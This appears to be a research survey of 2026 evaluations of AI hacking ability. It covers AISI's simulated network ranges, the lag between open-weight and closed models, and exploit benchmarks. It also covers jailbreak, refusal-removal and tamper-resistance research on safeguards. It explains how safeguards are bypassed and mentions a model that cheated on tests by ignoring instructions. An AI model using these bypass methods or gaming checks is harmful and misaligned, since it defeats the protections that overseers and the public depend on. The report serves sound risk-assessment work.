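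The Firefox test was easier than a real attack in two ways. The model attacked the JavaScript engine in isolation, whereas an attacker would also have to escape the browser's sandbox. The model also knew which code change was a security fix, but someone watching Mozilla's repository would first have to find it among the ordinary changes. The Windows exploits are useful only to an attacker who can already run code on the machine. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection take further work.

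They also conclude that a lone operator could now do this with "no specialized expertise". The experiment doesn't establish that, because security researchers built the test environment and the tools that checked each attempt, and no beginners took part. It does show that a model can do much of the reverse engineering that used to take weeks of a scarce expert's time.

### The Last Ones

Exploiting one flaw is a small part of most intrusions. The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, tests whether a model can keep an attack going across a company network of about 20 machines in four subnetworks. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the range. The model starts with access to the network, and AISI deliberately left a weak route through it.

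In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a run can use up to 100 million tokens, which cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A long attack produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the software around the model condenses the earlier record as the run continues.

Models improved steadily through 2025, but none finished the test. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, an unsigned summary of AISI's March 2026 findings, describes a sixfold improvement over 18 months. The best model in that comparison, Opus 4.6 from February 2026, completed about half the steps on average. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish.

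AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so its failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version completed both ranges in May. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

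| Model | The Last Ones, complete runs | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten runs are too few to measure small differences. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap as large as three successes against six would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved.

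The token limit also affects the scores. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached 100 million tokens, so an attacker who could pay for more might complete more runs. The step count also doesn't show whether a stalled model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. AISI raises this problem in interpreting the open-weight GLM-5.2, which got about as far as Opus 4.5.

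The larger weakness of The Last Ones is that nobody defends the network. It has no security staff and little defensive software, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms, so it can keep trying attacks without hiding them. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a similar limit. An AI agent took over both simulated networks when no defender opposed it, but the networks contained default passwords and passwords shared between services.

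### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, called Zero Energy, with no planted route for the model to find. It represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

The network keeps its corporate, management and research systems in three separate groups, each with its own accounts and permissions. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other protections, including a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection, software that looks for malicious activity on each machine. The model starts on a machine connected to the network, with no login credentials for the company's systems and no internet access. The testers give it no hints, only the goal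 of obtaining the scrambled form of the research administrator's password, and with it control of the research group's Windows machines.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, with one more run lost to an unrelated technical fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, although more time, more tokens or different prompts might have helped it. GPT-6.2 Astra could still fail sometimes, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about one time in twenty.

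GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) leads with the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the test. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. AISI did not publish a time for a human team attacking the same network.

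The models had no ready-made method for getting into some of the services they met, so they formed hypotheses, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges, where a model could get a long way by applying known techniques in the right order. A defender can't assume that closing all the well-known routes will keep a model out.

The test still made several things easier than they would be in a well-run company:

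- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- Automatic defences were running, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or responded to the attack.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the outside.
- AISI turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates login secrets, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
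- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

The router mistake matters most for interpreting the result because it in effect let the models start as an attacker who already had a foothold in the network. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence that they can break hardened internal systems, but weak evidence that they can get in from outside. AISI plans to test starting from inside and starting from outside separately in the next version.

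The network also has no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in most organisations. These omissions could make it easier or harder to attack than a real network, because a model has less to search through but no employee to trick and no neglected server to exploit. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because better software around the model, a larger budget or a skilled human partner could improve them.

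Another outside test, of GPT-6 Astra only, suggests how much the missing defenders could matter. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 100% on its individual network-attack challenges, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found almost no improvement in evading detection, a skill Zero Energy didn't require: GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and the older model 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This needn't contradict AISI's result, because "hardened" covers a wide range of defences and some of Zero Energy's were turned off.

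OpenAI calls for its strictest precautions when such abilities reach its "Critical" threshold. A model reaches that threshold if it can either develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is relevant to the second criterion, and AISI says its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models as Critical. Neither Zero Energy nor the N-day study shows that a model meets the first criterion, because Zero Energy is one simulated network and the N-day study gave the models flaws that someone else had already found.

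People who use GPT-6 Astra through OpenAI's service face safeguards that AISI's testers did not. In OpenAI's own tests with jailbreaks, the model refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers high-risk.

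## Tests comparing open-weight and closed models

To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, testers give an open-weight model and a series of closed models the same tasks. They then find the closed model with the most similar results and count the months between the two releases. The main estimates of the lag in hacking ability during 2026 fall between four and seven months, but they don't all measure the same thing.

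### Short tasks and long attacks

In July 2026 AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On AISI's 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier, and this held at all four difficulty levels. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind closed models in AISI's internal tests.

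GLM-5.2 was further behind on long attacks. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. That put it level with Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated both open-weight models, because it didn't adapt its testing software to them.

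The open-weight models were much cheaper to run:

| What AISI paid for | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| A range run of 100 million tokens | About $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2) or $1.19 (V4-Pro) |
| A short task | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| A short task | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (V4-Pro) |

The costs per task cover only tasks that both models in the pair solved every time, so they are probably a poor guide to the cost of the hardest ones. All the figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so the real costs may differ.

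An attacker could run V4-Pro on the range 71 times for the price of one run with Opus. The extra attempts help if the model fails by chance, because one of them may go better, but they don't help much if it always gets stuck at the same step.

### Building exploits

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's counterpart to AISI. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which implies a lag of four months. CAISI combined several benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, so it can place models on one scale even if they took different tests. On this scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to 91%.

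By July, though, Opus 4.6 was no longer near the top. CAISI's results for individual benchmarks show how far ahead the best closed models were. The ExploitBench score is the percentage of the benchmark's 16 abilities that a model demonstrated, calculated across all 41 browser flaws. CTF-Archive is a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
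| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on July 16, did better than GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the top US models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench. The top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The gap was widest at the most dangerous step, arbitrary code execution, which Kimi K3 achieved on none of the 41 flaws and the best closed models achieved on 20 on average. Kimi K3's score therefore reflects partial progress on many flaws, which isn't enough for an attacker to take over a browser.

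Kimi K3 looked better on The Last Ones. It averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best closed models, and finished the attack in one of ten runs. Its average was close to that of Opus 4.6, which was five months older and never finished the attack.

Zhipu's GLM-5.3 then made a large jump in August, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench according to jyn.dev's *A year to fix security*. That is close to the 57.2% CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, a model from April, although the two scores may come from slightly different set-ups. Even official results vary. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint one two weeks later.

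Anthropic has since also found GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview at building exploits (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*). CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model for hacking in a September 17 assessment quoted by Fasano and colleagues. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, 2026, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*). Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but the two government institutes don't, and their findings are consistent with Anthropic's.

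A smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, may matter more to attackers with little money. In Anthropic's tests, it put together a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Zhipu's prices, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026), an AI-written news summary.

GLM-5.3 did less well on longer attacks. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Because one success was enough to count, the result doesn't show how reliably the model can complete these attacks.

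In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. The headline of Pogorelec (2026), *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes this as cheating. Cheating can inflate a benchmark score if the benchmark checks only the final answer, but a real attacker wouldn't care how the model got the answer.

Epoch AI combines hacking benchmarks into a single index, the Cyber ECI. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on the index in October, had a score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

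### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with a closed model from June on three new ranges. AISI concluded that the lag between open-weight and closed models had "broadly held" since July. But because closed models had improved so much in the spring, open-weight developers were now catching up with models that were much better at hacking.

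*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both models used the same agent software and standard hacking tools, with no internet access and up to 200 million tokens per attempt. AISI turned off the safeguards on Mythos 5 and used Kimi K3.1 Pro as released. The test is therefore a fair comparison of the models' ability, but not of what the public can get from each one.

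The easiest of the three ranges, Doing Life, is a small company network that follows basic security guidance. For example, every machine has antivirus software, and weaker login methods are switched off. The model starts inside the network and must complete 23 steps. In the advanced version, it starts outside with no login details and must get in through a vulnerable website that AISI deliberately left exposed. The machines inside have security updates installed, and ordinary accounts have fewer rights. Zero Energy, the hardest range, has no planted route.

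| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro, complete attacks | Claude Mythos 5, complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

These results don't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is better at hacking. If both models had the same 25% chance of completing Doing Life on each run, their totals after ten runs each would still differ about four times in five. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and two in ten with a rate from 3% to 56%. AISI would need about 290 runs of each model to reliably distinguish a 30% success rate from a 20% one.

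"Comparable" here means that AISI found no clear difference, although there could be a fairly large one. Average progress is somewhat more informative, because even a failed run shows how far the model got. Kimi K3.1 Pro averaged 20 of the 23 steps on Doing Life, and Mythos 5 averaged 19. On the advanced version, Mythos 5 reached step 21 in its best run, close to completing the attack.

The zeros on Zero Energy also need careful interpretation. A model with a true success rate of p fails all 12 runs with probability (1 − p)^12. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 22%, so zero successes in 12 runs is compatible with any true rate up to about 22%. A model with a 5% success rate would fail all 12 runs more than half the time, yet an attacker who could keep trying without getting caught might find even a 5% rate useful.

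Even small samples can show very large differences, though. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs and this leading open-weight model in none of 12, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain. So in December the best closed models could do something that the open-weight model could do rarely or not at all. GPT-6 Astra, which also solved Zero Energy, dates from September. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model should match it between January and April 2027. According to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to reach the current closed frontier in 2027.

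Martin also reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. The comparison did not cover exploit development, Kimi K3's main weakness, so it doesn't show whether the newer model has overcome that weakness.

### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate (2026) | Open-weight model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Just under 7 months |
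| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Several benchmarks combined | About 4 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | New cyber ranges | About 4.5 months |

Some of the disagreement may come from the date from which people measure the lag. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), says that the best open-weight model "today" scores about the same as the top closed models from six to seven months earlier. The newsletter came out in late October, two months after GLM-5.3's weights. If Epoch AI counted back from October, the lag when GLM-5.3 was released was only four or five months, much like the other estimates. The lag at release shows how quickly open-weight developers catch up. Measured later, it shows how old the best downloadable abilities are, and it can grow until the next strong open-weight release.

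The estimated lag also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking benchmarks. If Mythos Preview would have done about as well on the new ranges, closed models had reached this level by April, and the lag is closer to six months.

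Different tests can rank the same two models differently. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On ExploitBench, which gives the most credit for taking full control, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, well below the 78.5% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model from July.

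GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. SecureWorld's *Alert* describes it as roughly in the same range as Mythos at targeted vulnerability detection, yet it scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. There may be almost no lag for a defender who wants to find and fix flaws, but bug-finding tests are a poor guide to whether an attacker can turn those flaws into working exploits.

One possible reason for this pattern is distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. A developer that trained its model on Claude's answers would get many examples of ordinary programming but very few of exploit development. AISI and CAISI turned those filters off to test the closed models, so they measured abilities that outsiders could hardly have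 copied. This could explain why Kimi K3 did well on standard benchmarks but so badly on ExploitBench.

That explanation is plausible for Kimi K3, but it doesn't mean that filters on closed models can hold open-weight developers back for long. According to Axios, Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. A developer doesn't need a competitor's answers to train a model this way, because the environment can show whether an attack worked.

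Benchmarks that anyone can download may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks of general ability and finds that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. Similarly, Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found that the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on its own unpublished software test.

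Tests can also make the lag look longer than it is. People who run private benchmarks often use an outside hosting company to keep their questions secret, and that company may serve a degraded copy of the model. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce two of the scores Zhipu had reported.

General ability is not a reliable measure of hacking ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall but only four months behind in hacking. Epoch AI found the reverse, with open-weight models an average of four months behind in general ability since January 2026 but six to seven months behind in hacking. The two organisations used different benchmarks and models, so both results could be right.

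A lag in months doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. When closed models are improving quickly, an open-weight model can be only a few months behind and still be much weaker. GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench after four months, but within weeks GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on the same benchmark.

### Epoch AI's patch-gap experiment

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could break into Firefox, which matters more to someone who uses the browser than how the model compares with closed models. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, publishes fixes in its source code before it ships them to users, and the experiment targeted the time in between, called the patch gap.

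Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to build an attack, and only information that was public when each Firefox version came out. When a Firefox user visited a web page, the attack had to read a file from the user's computer and send it to the attacker without any further click. The same access could expose saved passwords and the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. In one case it found an upcoming fix for a memory bug and developed a way to read and change memory inside the browser. Firefox's other protections still kept it from the file, so it added more stages to the attack. It diagnosed crashes and dropped approaches that weren't working, until a visit to the page was enough to reach the file. Neither Zhipu nor any other provider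 blocked the work.

Besides the patches, attacks on the newest versions needed a second, unpublished flaw to get around the browser's normal protections. Epoch AI reported this flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on October 27. An attacker repeating the method would now have to find another such flaw.

Six successes out of six is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the attacks relied on the same second flaw and so weren't fully independent. Even six independent successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 61%. The method worked on real, current software for several weeks, but its success rate could be lower now that Mozilla has closed that route.

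Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including early experiments and building a realistic offline copy of the environment. The lower figure better indicates what a group with a working set-up would pay for each new version. A group starting from nothing would also pay some of the higher cost, though it might not need everything researchers need for a careful test. Ament and colleagues meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. The information and tools they gave the model fit that description better than the budget or the people who built the set-up.

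GLM-5.3 is not necessarily better at this than Mythos Preview, which built exploits for only 8 of 18 Firefox patches in Anthropic's N-day study. Anthropic scored Mythos Preview on every patch in the set, whereas GLM-5.3 needed just one route into each Firefox version and could choose the most promising fix. But GLM-5.3 had to get past the protections of the whole browser, while Mythos Preview attacked only the part that runs JavaScript.

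Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed, even though Epoch AI spent around another $100,000 on computing. Ament and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They name Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet public, as a candidate. The failure could be consistent with the $20.40 attack on Chrome in Anthropic's tests if Anthropic gave the model a known flaw or an older version of the browser, because Epoch AI's attacks had to work against the version people were using at the time.

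## Experiments on removing and strengthening safeguards

AISI and CAISI turned off the closed models' extra safeguards in most of their ability tests. The public can't do that, so anyone who wants to misuse a closed model has to get past its safeguards first, and researchers can measure the time or money this takes. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model usually takes much less. A developer who wants protection to last after release has to build it into the weights, and attempts to do this have worked better for biology than for hacking.

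### Layers of protection around a closed model

A closed service usually combines a model trained to refuse harmful requests with filters and account reviews. The filters are often classifiers, programs that sort requests and answers into harmful and harmless. Some providers also check the model's written reasoning before it answers.

Layering safeguards helps because a harmful request has to get past all of them. If three layers each missed 10% of harmful requests, and their mistakes were unrelated, one harmful request in 1,000 would get through. In practice the mistakes are partly related, since wording that disguises a request's purpose well enough to get it past the model may also get it past a classifier.

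Account review matters because attackers can try again. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets chemical weapons help from GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4%. The figure for hacking may differ. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within about 50 attempts. If each failed attempt also had a 10% chance of getting the account banned (an invented rate), the chance of succeeding before a ban would be only about 12%. Bans give less protection against attackers who register new accounts automatically.

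### How hard closed models are to jailbreak

Davies (2025), a researcher at AISI, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that every leading model was still vulnerable to jailbreaks in December 2025. But the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. Davies credits this improvement to engineering work on safeguards, because differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

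FAR.AI, an American AI safety non-profit, tested the safeguards of four leading closed models in June and July 2026 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, then tried 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by an experienced tester. The requests covered hacking and four kinds of weapon: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these areas.

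| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost for Grok 4.5 fell to $24 for hacking alone. An attacker blocked by one provider can move to another, so the strongest safeguards mainly keep attackers from using abilities that models with weaker safeguards lack.

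Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may still be possible to jailbreak, despite the zeros. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, and finding no jailbreaks in 1,000 random ones is compatible with up to about 0.3% of the total working, or around 300,000 jailbreaks. FAR.AI also left out methods that adjust the attack according to the model's responses, which cost more but can be particularly effective against well-defended models. Even if no universal jailbreak works on a model, it can still comply with individual requests it should refuse, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did in OpenAI's own jailbreak tests.

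The tests used single requests, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, rather than agents. This matters for hacking because an agent that spends hours on an attack gives the safeguards many more chances to detect it, but can also split the work into steps that each look harmless. The automatic graders missed about 11% of successful hacking jailbreaks and rarely counted a failure as a success, so the counts of successful jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini are probably too low.

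### How quickly developers make repairs

A provider can repair a closed model for all its users at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI restored the previous version after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

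Developers don't always repair a model when they can. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 about two weeks before it tested Grok 4.5. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 was at least as vulnerable in the other four areas. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, competitors already use defences against every type of attack that worked. This suggests that the weaker models' developers could have done much better without new research.

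These results compare versions of a model, so they don't show how long a developer takes to fix a newly reported jailbreak. Davies's comparison gives a rough idea of the pace, since the rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours took six months, but it measures the combined strength of the safeguards rather than the repair of one flaw.

Developers of open-weight models can fix flaws only in their next release. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) found that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek's previous model still worked, unchanged, on V4-Pro. DeepSeek could have fixed this known problem before releasing V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers got past V4-Pro's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time.

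### Why refusals are easy to remove from downloaded weights

Refusal training mostly teaches a model when to decline a request and leaves the knowledge needed to answer it in place. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) showed that refusal in 13 open-weight chat models depended largely on a single pattern in each model's internal activity. Suppressing the pattern stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, with little effect on their other abilities. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

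Someone with the weights can make a change like this permanent, or fine-tune the model to comply. Casper and colleagues report that people have made thousands of text models this way. They say enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make doing so expensive. Closed models that customers can fine-tune through the provider's service share some of this weakness, but the provider can inspect the training data and withdraw the fine-tuned model.

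Safeguards would matter less if removing or bypassing them made the model much worse. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI discusses this loss of capability, called the "jailbreak tax", in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* One research group trained a model to refuse mathematics questions, and some jailbreaks then cut its accuracy by up to 92%. But Anthropic researchers found that the loss had almost disappeared in newer leading models. Gleave concludes that developers shouldn't rely on the jailbreak tax.

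Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek's V4-Pro to write and refine many of the harmful requests for their tests of closed models. The jailbroken model was still capable enough to produce technically specific requests, and outside experts rated most of them as viable.

### Safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

GLM-5.2's refusal rate depends heavily on the kind of request. CAISI gave it 30 requests for help with attacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose. It refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed. CAISI also gave it 10 tasks from ExploitBench, which require a working browser exploit but don't mention a victim, and it refused none of them.

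The non-profit SaferAI also got no refusals from GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks, according to a TechCrunch article cited in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. GLM-5.2's lack of refusals doesn't necessarily conflict with CAISI's results, because SaferAI's tasks may have resembled the exploit-building tasks more than the openly malicious requests.

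A model that refuses everything that looks like hacking also hinders defenders, as Hugging Face's staff found with closed models. The provider of a closed model can make exceptions for vetted users, but the developer of a downloadable model can't reliably check who is using it, so they have to choose one level of refusal for both attackers and defenders.

Zhipu appears to have taken more care with GLM-5.3. According to Axios, it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the safety controls. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Zhipu planned to keep the more sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners. Zhipu can enforce such restrictions on its own service, but not on a copy of the weights that has the same abilities.

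The added safeguards didn't hold up well. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time using simple techniques that never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. This comparison is Anthropic's own, so an independent replication would be useful. Even at the lowest bypass rate, the added safeguards offer little protection on a private machine. If each attempt had an independent 64% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 95% of the time, and no provider would see the failures.

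A developer that reports only how a model responds to direct requests can make it look safer than it is. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or hacking attacks, but with up to 99.4% when a simple bypass was used.

All these tests leave the weights unchanged. Someone who runs GLM-5.2 privately can remove its refusals altogether, so CAISI treats its results for the model as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it.

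### Training weights to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training aims to make a model's safeguards survive later fine-tuning. The developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model to recover a harmful ability, then adjusts the weights so that this fine-tuning works less well. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

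Qi, Wei and colleagues later found, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), that small changes to the fine-tuning set-up could defeat this method and a similar one. In some cases it was enough to change the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the training examples.

The weakness is that the developer has to choose which attacks to simulate during training, and an attacker can use a different one after release. A safeguard reported to resist tampering therefore needs to hold against testers who are trying to break it, not only against the attacks the developer trained for.

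### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Fine-tuning can quickly restore answers that a model was trained to refuse, because the information is still in its weights. If the model never learned the material, the attacker has to train it on that material, which takes more data and computing power.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered documents related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times better than the post-training defences the researchers compared them with. They did about as well as ordinary models on unrelated tasks.

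The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. More seriously, the models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so an agent with web access can look up what its developer filtered out of the training data. The models were also small compared with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and a larger model might learn more from what the filter misses.

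According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI researchers found that the filtering they applied to gpt-oss was ineffective. Casper and colleagues think filtering protects best when it removes a whole area of science or engineering, and less well when it targets a narrow scientific topic or a general tendency, such as willingness to comply with harmful requests.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

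Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. For biology, the researchers trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it as an agent on capture-the-flag challenges.

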